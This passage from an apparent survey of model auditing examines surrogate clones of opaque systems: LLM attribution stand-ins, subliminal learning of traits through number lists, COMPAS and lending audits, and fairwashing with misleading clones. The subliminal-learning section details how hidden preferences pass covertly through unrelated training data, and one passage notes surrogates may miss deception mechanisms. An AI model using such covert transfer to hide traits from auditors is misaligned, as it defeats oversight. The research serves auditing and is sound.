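A stand-in may be reliable on some questions but not others. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether the same sentence in the passage had the largest effect on both Qwen 2.5-14B and GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by Qwen's *support*, meaning how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence.

Qwen named GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 percent of the time on the third of questions with the most support, and 47 percent of the time on the rest. On that top third, picking a sentence at random would have been right 29 percent of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question, 63 percent. So a large part of Qwen's success came from easy cases in which the relevant sentence resembles the question.

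The pattern was similar for five other models that the researchers queried through an API, and when they used a smaller Llama model as the stand-in. The ranking uses only the stand-in's attributions, so an outsider could apply it to a closed model. Ranking by Qwen's confidence didn't help, because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence.

The method works mainly when the answer is "true", because the passage often states the relevant fact in one sentence. A "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, and deleting a sentence can't reveal that. More importantly for an auditor, Qwen was a poor guide to other models' errors. When a target was wrong and Qwen was right, they had the same top sentence only 40 to 49 percent of the time, even on the questions with the most support. When both gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 66 to 80 percent. A stand-in can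 explain a target's mistake only if it makes the same one, and an outsider doesn't usually know in advance which mistakes the two models share.

### Closed models that reveal only text

These measurements need soft outputs, so the study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide any log-probabilities to users. The closed models it included, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are no longer their makers' newest.

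An outsider who sees only the model's text could ask the same question many times and count the answers to estimate the log-odds. But if the log-odds are 10, the less likely answer appears only about once in 22,000 replies. The outsider could also delete sentences from the prompt and check whether the answer changes, but this would miss any sentence that only makes the model more confident.

Even when a closed model returns probabilities, it may omit some that are needed for a comparison. The hosted models returned probabilities for only the 19 most likely first tokens. When a model was almost certain of "true", "false" sometimes wasn't among them, and the researchers had to leave out that comparison. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, they could make a median of 75 percent of the comparisons, and the missing ones were those where a hosted model was most confident.

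The original model may also change while someone is studying it. GPT-4o's attributions had a correlation of 0.953 between repeated runs close together, and 0.891 with a run from about two months earlier. Gemini gave identical results in five repeated runs, but these had a correlation of only 0.925 with its earlier run.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe this as a versioning problem. They also point out that a closed service may contain hidden instructions, filters, web search or several models, so someone who copies its answers may be copying all of these together. They conclude that closed models can't support claims about internal mechanisms, because the necessary evidence isn't available.

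This makes a reassuring result from a surrogate hard to interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if researchers examine an interpretable surrogate and find no mechanism that produces deception. The target could still have such a mechanism, and the surrogate may contain mechanisms that the target doesn't, because different methods can produce matching answers, as with the two lending programs.

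### Copying a chatbot's style

Researchers can train an open model to imitate a closed one by using the closed model's outputs as training data. In 2023 this looked like a cheap way to reproduce ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested the approach by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The results looked excellent at first. The models followed instructions much better than before, and crowd workers rated their outputs as competitive with ChatGPT's.

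In targeted tests, however, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's style, but not its factual knowledge or its ability to write code and solve problems. According to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, the raters missed this because the imitators sounded so much like ChatGPT.

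This is the language-model version of a clone that scores well on the queries used to build it and badly elsewhere. The raters were in effect judging how well the clone matched the original's style, and treating that as evidence that it matched in other ways. The result is out of date because it depended on small base models from 2023. The paper suggests that a group with an equally capable base model could easily copy another model's persona and behavior.

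Later research found that a student can also pick up things that seem to be missing from its training data altogether.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
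3. They fine-tune a student model on these lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it answers "cat" more often than before.

The usual explanation was that teacher and student have to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's if both started from the same weights. If a small change to the teacher's weights produced both a preference for cats and a preference for certain numbers, a student trained on those numbers can therefore acquire the preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues also tried to pass traits between models with different starting points, but failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reported the same failure for three animals, tested in both directions between a Qwen and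 an OLMo model.

Newer experiments show that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They compared each student with control students trained on number lists from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student favored the animal more than every control did, and the typical gain when it did. Pythia and OLMo are two families of open models.

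| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains between different models are mostly tiny, and the largest ones for Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. This could partly explain why other researchers found nothing.

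Soft outputs transmitted the preference more reliably. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, even with text about the animal filtered out. The training signal still included the teacher's probabilities for animal words, even when those words didn't appear in the text. In a smaller test that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced the effect.

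Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained the whole model. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it doesn't always require LoRA.

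The effect can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers after training when the system prompt was the same as in training. With an empty system prompt, it named the wolf in 12.9 percent, compared with 8.9 percent before training.

Tang and colleagues also tested what in the number lists transmits the preference. They kept only how often the teacher used each number at the start of its lists, a pattern nobody reading the lists would notice, and made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists transmitted 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

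Subliminal learning matters for outsiders who train a language model on a closed model's answers and then study the copy. The copy may share traits with the original that are unrelated to any of the queries, which could in principle help an auditor look for hidden traits. This isn't a concern for readable clones, since a decision tree trained on loan decisions can't represent an unrelated trait like a fondness for cats.

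An outside auditor rarely has a closed model's base model, and without it the transfer is usually weak, so a trait's absence from the copy is only weak evidence that the original lacks it. A trait that does appear may also differ from the original's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, so a copy that favors wolves might have learned from a model that prefers another animal. The auditor would also need a control copy, trained the same way on another model's answers, to check that the preference didn't come from the copy's own base model or from the fine-tuning.

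## Audits of deployed systems that outsiders could not open

An auditor often can't query a system in daily use. Courts and police forces, for example, don't let outsiders run hypothetical defendants through their software. Outsiders can sometimes get a file of past cases and their scores through a public records request or an official release. The inputs in such a file are real, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what a plausible case looks like. But the file contains only the inputs that someone recorded and released, and the auditor can't add new cases to check how the system would score them.

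### Subtracting one model from another

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) audits a black-box risk score using data that includes some inputs, the score and the later outcome for each person. It trains one transparent model, the clone, to predict the score and a second to predict the outcome. Where the two models differ, the score may overstate or understate how risky people turned out to be.

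Both are additive models, which have the form

$$g(\hat y) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $h_i$ is a curve showing how much each value of input $i$ adds to the prediction. The optional $h_{ij}$ terms do the same for pairs of inputs, and $g$ sets the scale. Tan and colleagues chose this form because one additive model can be subtracted from another, curve by curve, which has no obvious equivalent for decision trees. If the clone of the lender's model added 0.6 to the risk of applicants who had just changed jobs, and the outcome model added 0.2, the lender would seem to penalize new jobs more than repayment records justify.

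The subtraction makes sense only if scores and outcomes are on the same scale. Where a score didn't rise steadily with the real risk, the researchers first stretched or compressed it until it did. They also retrained both models on many subsets of the data to estimate which differences were larger than chance would produce.

The method was tested on two scores whose inputs were known. One was a published formula for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The formula was applied to 126,457 stops, each with 40 recorded inputs, and the clone recovered those three weights and gave every other input a weight of zero. This was an easy target because the formula is itself an additive model.

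The other test used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police say the score uses eight of the 16 inputs in their file. The clone's curves were flat for the other eight, which include race and sex. The outcome model did use those eight, so they contained information that a less accurate clone might have used by mistake. In both tests, though, the file contained every input the score used.

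The third system was Lending Club's loan rating, whose formula is secret. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default much more for loans made in 2007 and 2008 than for later ones. The clone showed the same pattern but a much smaller effect, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the company was slow to update its model. Another possible explanation is that the outcome model was trained on defaults that happened after the housing crash, which nobody rating a loan in 2007 could have seen.

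### ProPublica's model of a criminal risk score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the calculation secret. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4 percent of the matches were wrong.

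ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, fitted to data on 6,172 defendants, that predicts whether a defendant's COMPAS score was medium or high rather than low. This clone has eleven weights and a constant. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending.

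The 45 percent applies to one kind of defendant. The constant is −1.526 and the weight for being Black is 0.477, so for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier crimes and doesn't reoffend, the probabilities of a higher score are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.526}} \approx 17.9\% \text{ if white}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1.526-0.477}} \approx 25.9\% \text{ if Black}$$

The second is 1.45 times the first. If both men had five earlier crimes, the same weights would give 45 and 57 percent, and the second would be 1.26 times the first.

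ProPublica included later reoffending to compare people who turned out to be equally risky, which is a reasonable test of fairness. But it also shows that the regression is a weak description of how COMPAS works. Later reoffending has a weight of 0.686, larger than the weight for being Black, and COMPAS can't have used something that hadn't happened yet. The weight must come from things that COMPAS did use and the regression lacked, such as questionnaire answers or a finer measure of age. The weight on race could have arisen in the same way.

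ProPublica's best-known finding, which doesn't depend on a clone, is that among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had been rated medium or high risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by outside researchers, concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and hadn't shown that COMPAS was biased. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later reported a problem in how ProPublica had built its two-year reoffending files, which other researchers had used widely.

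### A second clone, and a test for missing inputs

Tan and colleagues applied their method to ProPublica's data. The table compares their clone of the score with the model of real outcomes.

| Input | Clone of COMPAS compared with outcomes |
|---|---|
| Number of earlier crimes | About the same |
| Age 20 to 70 | About the same |
| Age 18 and 19 | Low risk in the clone, highest risk in the outcomes |
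| Race | A wider gap between Black and white defendants in the clone |
| Sex | Women's risk too high in the clone, men's too low |

Only 3 percent of the people in the data were 18 to 20 years old, so the result for teenagers is based on few cases. The outcomes are also an imperfect standard because they may reflect past discrimination against Black people.

The clone was not very faithful, with a typical error of 2.0 points on the 10-point scale. If the scores were spread evenly, answering 5.5 every time would give a typical error of 2.9, so the clone would account for about half of the variation. A random forest, which is a more flexible model, did no better. More data made little difference, since the error was still about 2.1 with only 1,000 defendants in total and fell only to 1.98 when 3,000 extra defendants were added.

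That suggests the file lacks inputs that the score uses, and Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. If a missing input also helps to predict reoffending, the clone and the outcome model should do badly on the same people, so they measured the correlation between the two models' errors. It was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three systems.

The test can't detect an input that affects the score but doesn't predict the outcome. An auditor might especially want to find such an input, because it would penalize people for something irrelevant. The test could also wrongly suggest that an input is missing if both models do badly on the same rare kinds of defendant. For COMPAS, however, the company's own documents show that the file was incomplete.

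### Reading the effect of age from the lowest scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that ProPublica had misrepresented how the score depends on age. ProPublica's regression put defendants into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it treated an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike. But in the curve that Rudin and colleagues later estimated for the violence score, the effect of age falls by about 0.9 points between 18 and 24, nearly as much as between 25 and 45. Since race and age are correlated in the data, the regression's weight on race can include part of that difference. Their 2018 preprint of the same title had wrongly described ProPublica's model as linear in age.

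They then tried to work out the effect of age without knowing the missing inputs. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = -w_1 \cdot \text{age} - w_2 \cdot \text{age at first arrest} + w_3 \cdot \text{violence} + w_4 \cdot \text{work and education} + w_5 \cdot \text{noncompliance}$$

Only the two ages can lower this score. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to someone who has just been arrested for the first time and has no other risk factors. For that person the two ages are equal, so if the guide is right, the lowest scores should fall linearly with age.

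The researchers plotted the raw scores, which are finer than the 1 to 10 scale, against age. The points had a sharp but bent lower edge. For the general score, this edge fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, 0.033 up to about 50, and 0.021 after that. They concluded that the effect of age is nonlinear and that the guide is wrong.

This argument uses the data more cleverly than an ordinary regression, which can mistake a missing input for an effect of age. But it assumes that at nearly every age, somebody in the file had no risk factors at all. Rudin and colleagues could check this only for the inputs they had:

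| Part of the questionnaire | Used in | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General score | 4 of 4 |
| History of violence | Violence score | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violence score | 3 of 5 |
| Work and education | Both scores | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General score | 0 of 10 |

The auditors had 11 of the 26 items behind the violence score and only 4 of the 26 behind the general score. If almost every teenager gets some points for work and education, because few have held a steady job, the lowest scores at 18 would be too high. The lower edge of the scores would then be steepest among the young, as the auditors found, even if the formula were a straight line in age.

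The two transparent accounts also seem to disagree about teenagers. In Tan and colleagues' clone, being 18 or 19 lowers the score, while in the reconstruction the youngest defendants get the most points for age. Both could be right, because the clone describes the average score at each age and the reconstruction describes the lowest. Teenagers might, for example, get many points for age but few for substance abuse, though nobody can check this without the missing answers.

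### How much is left for race?

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted their age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder. For the general score, their best model had a typical error of 0.521 without race as an input and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

The score may still depend somewhat on race. About half of the defendants in ProPublica's sample were Black. With two groups of equal size, an improvement from 0.521 to 0.506 is about what we would expect if race, or something correlated with it, shifted the score by 0.25 points. For a defendant under 33, being four or five years younger shifts the score by the same amount on the researchers' age curve.

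Their stronger argument is that a clone's use of race doesn't show that the original uses it. For every model that used race, they found one without it that was almost as accurate. In separate work in 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici examined the whole set of models that approximate COMPAS well and identified those that rely on race the most and the least.

After Rudin and colleagues removed the age curve from the score, criminal history predicted surprisingly little of what remained. They worried that the score might depend more on questions that reflect poverty, such as how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage. They later found that criminal history had predicted so little partly because they had counted the wrong thing.

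### The company's replies

Northpointe replied to the 2020 paper in the same journal, and *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and discusses the reply. The company called the equation in its guide "clearly informal" and wrote that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. This does not confirm the age curve, but it removes the main reason to believe that the relationship with age is a straight line.

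The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the plot of criminal history showed a somewhat clearer lower edge, so their earlier finding of a weak effect was at least partly due to their own data. Fidelity measures would not have revealed this, because they can't distinguish an input the original ignores from one the clone-builder computed incorrectly.

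The number of inputs to COMPAS is in dispute. In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected to an article that gave the number as 137. The company said that most of those questions assess a person's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues count 26 questionnaire items for each of the two scores, and the published violence formula has five terms. If the company counts each group of questions as one input, that might explain the gap between six and 26, but six still doesn't match five. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, from 2026, describes COMPAS as combining information from 137 questions. The wider argument also continues, and Rodà (2025) reviews the claims and evidence from both sides.

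The missing inputs weaken one finding less than the others. Rudin and colleagues list people with long records who had the lowest possible violence score, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges. If only age can lower the score, an answer missing from the researchers' data could explain why a score looks too high but not why it looks too low. The most likely explanation for these low scores is that someone entered data incorrectly or left it out. The researchers also cite a prisoner who was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS form. He couldn't show that the error had affected his score, because he didn't know the formula.

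### A bank that could check its own copies

Outsiders can't measure how well their clones of COMPAS match the software on new defendants, but a bank that copies its own model can compare the two on new cases, as in Unceta and colleagues' work at BBVA.

Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020), in *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability*, returned to the Mexican mortgage data and this time limited the size of the tree. The original was again a gradient-boosted model with an accuracy of 79 percent. They trained each copy on a million queries from a normal distribution, balanced between the two answers, and averaged the results over ten runs.

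| Copy | Disagreement on invented applicants | Disagreement on real applicants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12.8% | 9.5% | 75.8% |
| Tree of depth 1 | 30.1% | 29.1% | 61.9% |
| Tree of depth 2 | 23.3% | 14.1% | 72.2% |
| Tree of depth 3 | 21.2% | 12.5% | 71.7% |
| Tree with no depth limit | 17.2% | 10.5% | 73.1% |

(Elsewhere in the paper they give accuracies of 59.1 percent for the smallest trees and 76 percent for the largest.)

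The tree of depth 3, which anyone could read, differed from the bank's model on one real applicant in eight. Letting the tree grow without limit reduced the disagreement only slightly. The logistic regression copy did best, and it was also more accurate than a logistic regression trained directly on the bank's records, which was right 73 percent of the time. The invented applicants made these copies look worse than they were, although they had made the copy of the Lending Club network look far better than it was.

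The 12.5 percent disagreement rate is still hard to judge because we don't know how many applicants the original model rejected. Since 77 percent of applicants repaid, a model with 79 percent accuracy could have predicted default for anywhere from 2 to 44 percent of them. A copy that approved everyone would disagree with the original on exactly those applicants, so we can't tell whether the small tree is more faithful than that copy.

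Unceta and colleagues note that the same attributes were most important in the logistic regression and the trees, which they take as a sign that the copies are consistent. In their first study, the same attributes also mattered most in the boosted model and its tree copy. That comparison is more informative because it includes the original, but an outsider couldn't have made it.

### When the company publishes the copy

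Unceta and colleagues suggest that a company that wants to keep its model secret could release a copy for auditors to inspect. They think this might encourage companies to open their products to audits. But they warn that the copy would deliberately leave out sensitive aspects of the original, so people might not trust it to represent what matters about the model in use. They recommend that the company at least disclose what type of model it used for the copy, and suggest that a certified party could do the copying.

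The same paper describes how to build a copy without a sensitive attribute, so that a bank can replace a biased model. But if the bank publishes the copy and keeps using the old model, the copy hides the bias. Suppose the bank's model treats men and women differently in 1 percent of cases, and the bank publishes a tree built without sex as an input. Leaving out sex might lower the tree's fidelity by only about one percentage point. An auditor who compared the tree with a random sample of decisions might measure 95 percent agreement and miss the bias, unless they also checked whether the mismatches had something in common.

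### Explaining a decision to a regulator

According to Unceta and colleagues, financial regulators want a model's coefficients to be accessible and make sense to people who know the field. European data-protection law requires companies to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, though lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Unceta and colleagues propose using copies of the model to meet both demands, with the logistic regression shown to the regulator and short decision trees used to explain decisions to clients.

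Whether this works depends on which model makes the decisions. If the bank switches to the logistic regression, the coefficients show how decisions are made, but accuracy falls by about three points. If the bank keeps the boosted model, the copy would predict the wrong decision for about one applicant in ten, so it couldn't explain those decisions. Even for the other nine, the bank's model may have followed a different rule, as with the two lending programs.

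In the 2016 *Loomis* case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS score as advice, but required any report that includes the score to carry a warning that Northpointe's secrecy has prevented disclosure of how the factors are weighed. Northpointe says agencies using the tool have full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues reply that the person being scored has no such access, and the legal scholar Brandon Garrett adds that judges understand the calculation no better than the defense does.

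### Testing the audits themselves

The COMPAS dispute revealed problems that rarely arise in a benchmark, where researchers give the clone every input in a clean table. The Broward County records contained wrong matches and probably typing errors, the guide simplified the formula, and outsiders counted charges where the software counted arrests. Several of these problems were found only because the company replied or ProPublica had published its data and code.

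A benchmark can show which audit method gets the right answer. Researchers could write a risk score with 26 questionnaire items and a known effect of age, calculate it for several thousand people, and release only four items. They could then apply ProPublica's regression, the additive clone and the lowest-score method to the same released data, and see which came closest to the true age curve and which wrongly found an effect of race. The New York and Chicago tests did not go this far, because the auditors had all the inputs.

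## What people learn from a clone, and whether it explains the original

People can read a clone correctly and still misunderstand the original. Bastani and colleagues tested how well people read the trees their algorithm extracts. They recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning and showed them clones of a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and of a controller that balances a pole on a cart.

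For the forest, the students read a tree with 31 nodes and a *rule list*, a chain of if-then rules where the first one that applies gives the answer. For the controller, they read a tree with 15 nodes and a *decision set*, whose if-then rules have no order. The questions included whether the clone rates otherwise healthy patients over 50 as high-risk, and which patients a hospital should target with a program to help smokers quit.

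The students answered the diabetes questions more accurately with the tree than with the rule list, although the tree was much larger. For the controller, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. One question about the rule list required students to see that only the first three rules mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65 percent got it right, compared with 91 percent for the corresponding question about the tree.

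Bastani and colleagues used the original models' outputs to work out the true answers to most of the questions. On the four diabetes questions they checked, the tree matched the forest's answer every time and the rule list matched it three times. But they had no group of students without a clone, so the study doesn't show how much anyone learned about the forest.

The tree did reveal an odd pattern in the forest's predictions. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with certain other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, had a lower predicted risk of diabetes. A physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have helped them reduce their risk. In the records, patients in the same age and cholesterol group with no earlier visits had a higher risk than those with one, which fits this explanation.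 A hospital that relied on the forest might therefore stop preventive care for patients whose risk is lower because of that care.

The researchers confirmed that the forest shows the same pattern. An outsider could confirm this by querying it with and without the diagnosis, but would need patient records to test the physician's explanation.

### A biased bail model that law students trusted

A faithful clone can make people trust a model they would reject if they could see inside it, as Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in *How do I fool you?* (2019). They asked 47 law students, who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use and which it should ignore. Race and gender topped the list to ignore, while previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court topped the list to use.

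The researchers then built a model that did the opposite: it used race and gender and ignored the other two features. Its predictions were correct for 83 percent of held-out defendants. They made it a readable set of rules so they could show it to people, and built three clones of it. Each of 41 students saw either the original or one clone and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

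| What the students saw | Race and gender? | Jail and missed court dates? | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Clone with both pairs | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Clone with neither pair | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Clone with only the approved pair | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Fidelity was nearly the same for all three clones, so it can't explain the differences. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. When they gave reasons, most mentioned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

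Six other participants could ask for different clones of the same model, including ones that showed separately how it treats defendants of each race. Only one of the six trusted the model. The test was very small, but an outsider can easily copy the method by building a separate tree for each group.

### How a clone can leave out the input that matters

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a clone can match the original on every realistic input without using any of the same features. Suppose a lender approves applicants whenever a feature $x_2$ is at least zero, and another feature, $x_1$, always equals $x_2$ among real applicants. A clone that approves applicants whenever $x_1$ is at least zero has perfect fidelity on real applicants. If the lender shouldn't be using $x_2$, inspecting the clone won't reveal that it does.

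Few inputs match so exactly, so a second theorem covers approximate matches. It combines three kinds of disagreement:

- $L$, between the original and its best readable clone
- $\epsilon_R$, between the original and the best complex model that avoids the forbidden inputs
- $\epsilon_A$, the extra disagreement from keeping those inputs out of a readable copy of that complex model

Then some readable clone that doesn't use the forbidden inputs disagrees with the original on at most a share $L + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$ of inputs. If $L$ and $\epsilon_R$ are each 1 percent and $\epsilon_A$ is 0.5 percent, that clone's fidelity is at least 96.5 percent.

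Both results apply to realistic inputs. Unrealistic queries can separate the two inputs, as with age and time in the job. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently and each is equally likely to be above or below zero, the clone disagrees with the lender's model on half the queries.

### Choosing the clone that looks fairest

A company that has to explain an unfair model could deliberately choose a misleading clone. Many clones may be about equally faithful to the model, so the company can search among them for one that looks fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the term "fairwashing", from their paper's title *Fairwashing*, for creating the false impression that a model is fair.

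One measure of unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favorable answers. If a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, the gap is 10 percentage points. A clone that refuses 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the refused women has no gap, because it approves 55 percent of each group. It still agrees with the lender's model on 1,900 of the 2,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95 percent.

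The researchers' program, LaundryML, looks for rule lists that make this sum small:

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Here $K$ is the number of rules, and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on looking fair. The program lists 50 candidates for each setting. The researchers picked the most faithful of those with at most half the original's gap.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the experiment with more datasets and several types of original and clone. The table compares the results. For 2021, it gives the lowest fidelity that logistic regression clones reached across the originals and four measures of unfairness.

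| Study and task | Groups compared | Original's gap | Clone's gap | Clone's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, income | Women and men | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| 2019, reoffending | Black and white defendants | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |
| 2021, income | Women and men | 16–17 points | Less than half | Over 92% |
| 2021, bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | Less than half | Over 96% |
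| 2021, reoffending | Black and white defendants | 24–28 points | Less than half | Over 81% |
| 2021, credit card default | Women and men | 2–3 points | Less than half | Over 90% |

The credit card result means little because there was hardly any gap to hide. The 2019 clone of the reoffending model disagreed with the original about a quarter of the time, which should make an auditor suspicious. The income and marketing clones are more worrying because their fidelity looks good.

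In the 2021 study, testing the clones on new people didn't expose them, because their fidelity and unfairness were about the same as for the people used to build them. The clones also matched models they weren't built to imitate. On the income data, one had a fidelity of 95 percent to the neural network it imitated, and 93 to 95 percent to three other types of model. A company could therefore update its model and keep publishing the same misleading clone.

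The 2019 study also built local clones for 2,634 women whom the income model had put in the lower bracket. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same answer as the model and had a gap of zero. This is easier than it sounds, because each list only had to match the model on that one woman, so a rule that put everyone similar to her in the lower bracket would pass.

### Pushing a question down the tree

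A decision-tree clone can also hide discrimination even when it tests for the trait being discriminated against. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that never lends to ogres and lends to elves only if they earn at least 10 coins a month. A tree that tests income first fits these decisions as well as one that first tests whether the applicant is an elf, so the discriminatory test can appear lower in the tree.

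A standard tree-learning program picks the question that leaves the most uniform groups. It scores each question by the average *Gini impurity* of the resulting groups, and lower is better. A group with a share $p$ of approvals has an impurity of $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$. In a sample of ten creatures, six are elves and five earn enough, including three of the elves. Asking about salary scores 0.24 and asking about species scores 0.30, so the tree starts with salary.

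Wilhelm and Zweig prove that if the inputs are independent and the bank requires a favorable value on every one, the question with the fewest favorable values comes first. A bank that chooses the sample can therefore move the species question down by including more elves.

The damage is greater if a regulator limits the tree's depth to keep it readable. Suppose the bank refuses every ogre and approves every elf who earns enough. Suppose also that 90 percent of applicants are elves and half of each species earns enough. A tree with one question approves everyone with a high salary. It is wrong only about the high-earning ogres, who make up 5 percent of applicants, so its fidelity is 95 percent even though it omits species.

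Letting the regulator choose the sample doesn't solve the problem. Suppose instead that half the applicants are ogres and half are elves. The bank refuses everyone with a low salary, approves everyone with a high one, and approves only elves with a medium one. If a quarter of each species has a low salary, half a medium one and a quarter a high one, the bank approves 75 percent of elves and 25 percent of ogres, but the tree still splits on salary first.

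These toy examples show that the question that reveals discrimination can end up low in the tree or missing from it. They have independent inputs and very simple rules, so they don't show how often this happens with real models. An auditor could detect the discrimination at all of these banks by comparing approval rates for elves and ogres, without reading the tree.

### Signs that a clone hides unfairness

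Comparing fidelity for each group fails as a check in the example of the 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The clone agrees with the lender on 95 percent of each group, but its errors go in opposite directions. It refuses 50 men the lender approved and approves 50 women the lender refused.

*Washing The Unwashable*, by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, presents a detector for this. For each group, it measures how often the clone repeats the original's favorable answers and how often it turns an unfavorable answer into a favorable one. In the lender's case, the clone repeats 92 percent of the approvals for men and all of those for women. It approves none of the men the original refused, but 10 percent of the women. The detector combines such differences into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. It needs only both models' decisions on real cases and the group each person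 belongs to.

In one test on the reoffending data, halving a tree's gap made this number about four times as large. But the threshold matters a lot. When the original had a gap of 21.4 points and the threshold was 0.2, a company that knew about the detector could still publish a clone with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could achieve was 10.7 points.

The threshold can't be zero, because honest clones also hide some unfairness. Suppose a clone repeats a share $T$ of the original's approvals and wrongly approves a share $F$ of its refusals, with the same rates in both groups. Then

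$$\text{gap}_C = (T - F)\,\text{gap}_O$$

If $T$ is 90 percent and $F$ is 10 percent, a 10-point gap in the original shrinks to 8 points in the clone, even though nobody tried to hide it. An outsider who builds their own clone should therefore measure the gap from the original's decisions, not the clone's.

They can also report the range of gaps across clones with the same fidelity, instead of the gap in a single clone. Aïvodji and colleagues searched for the lowest and highest gaps among such clones. If the range is wide, the gap in any one clone is weak evidence about the original. Even so, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can rule out fairwashing in general.

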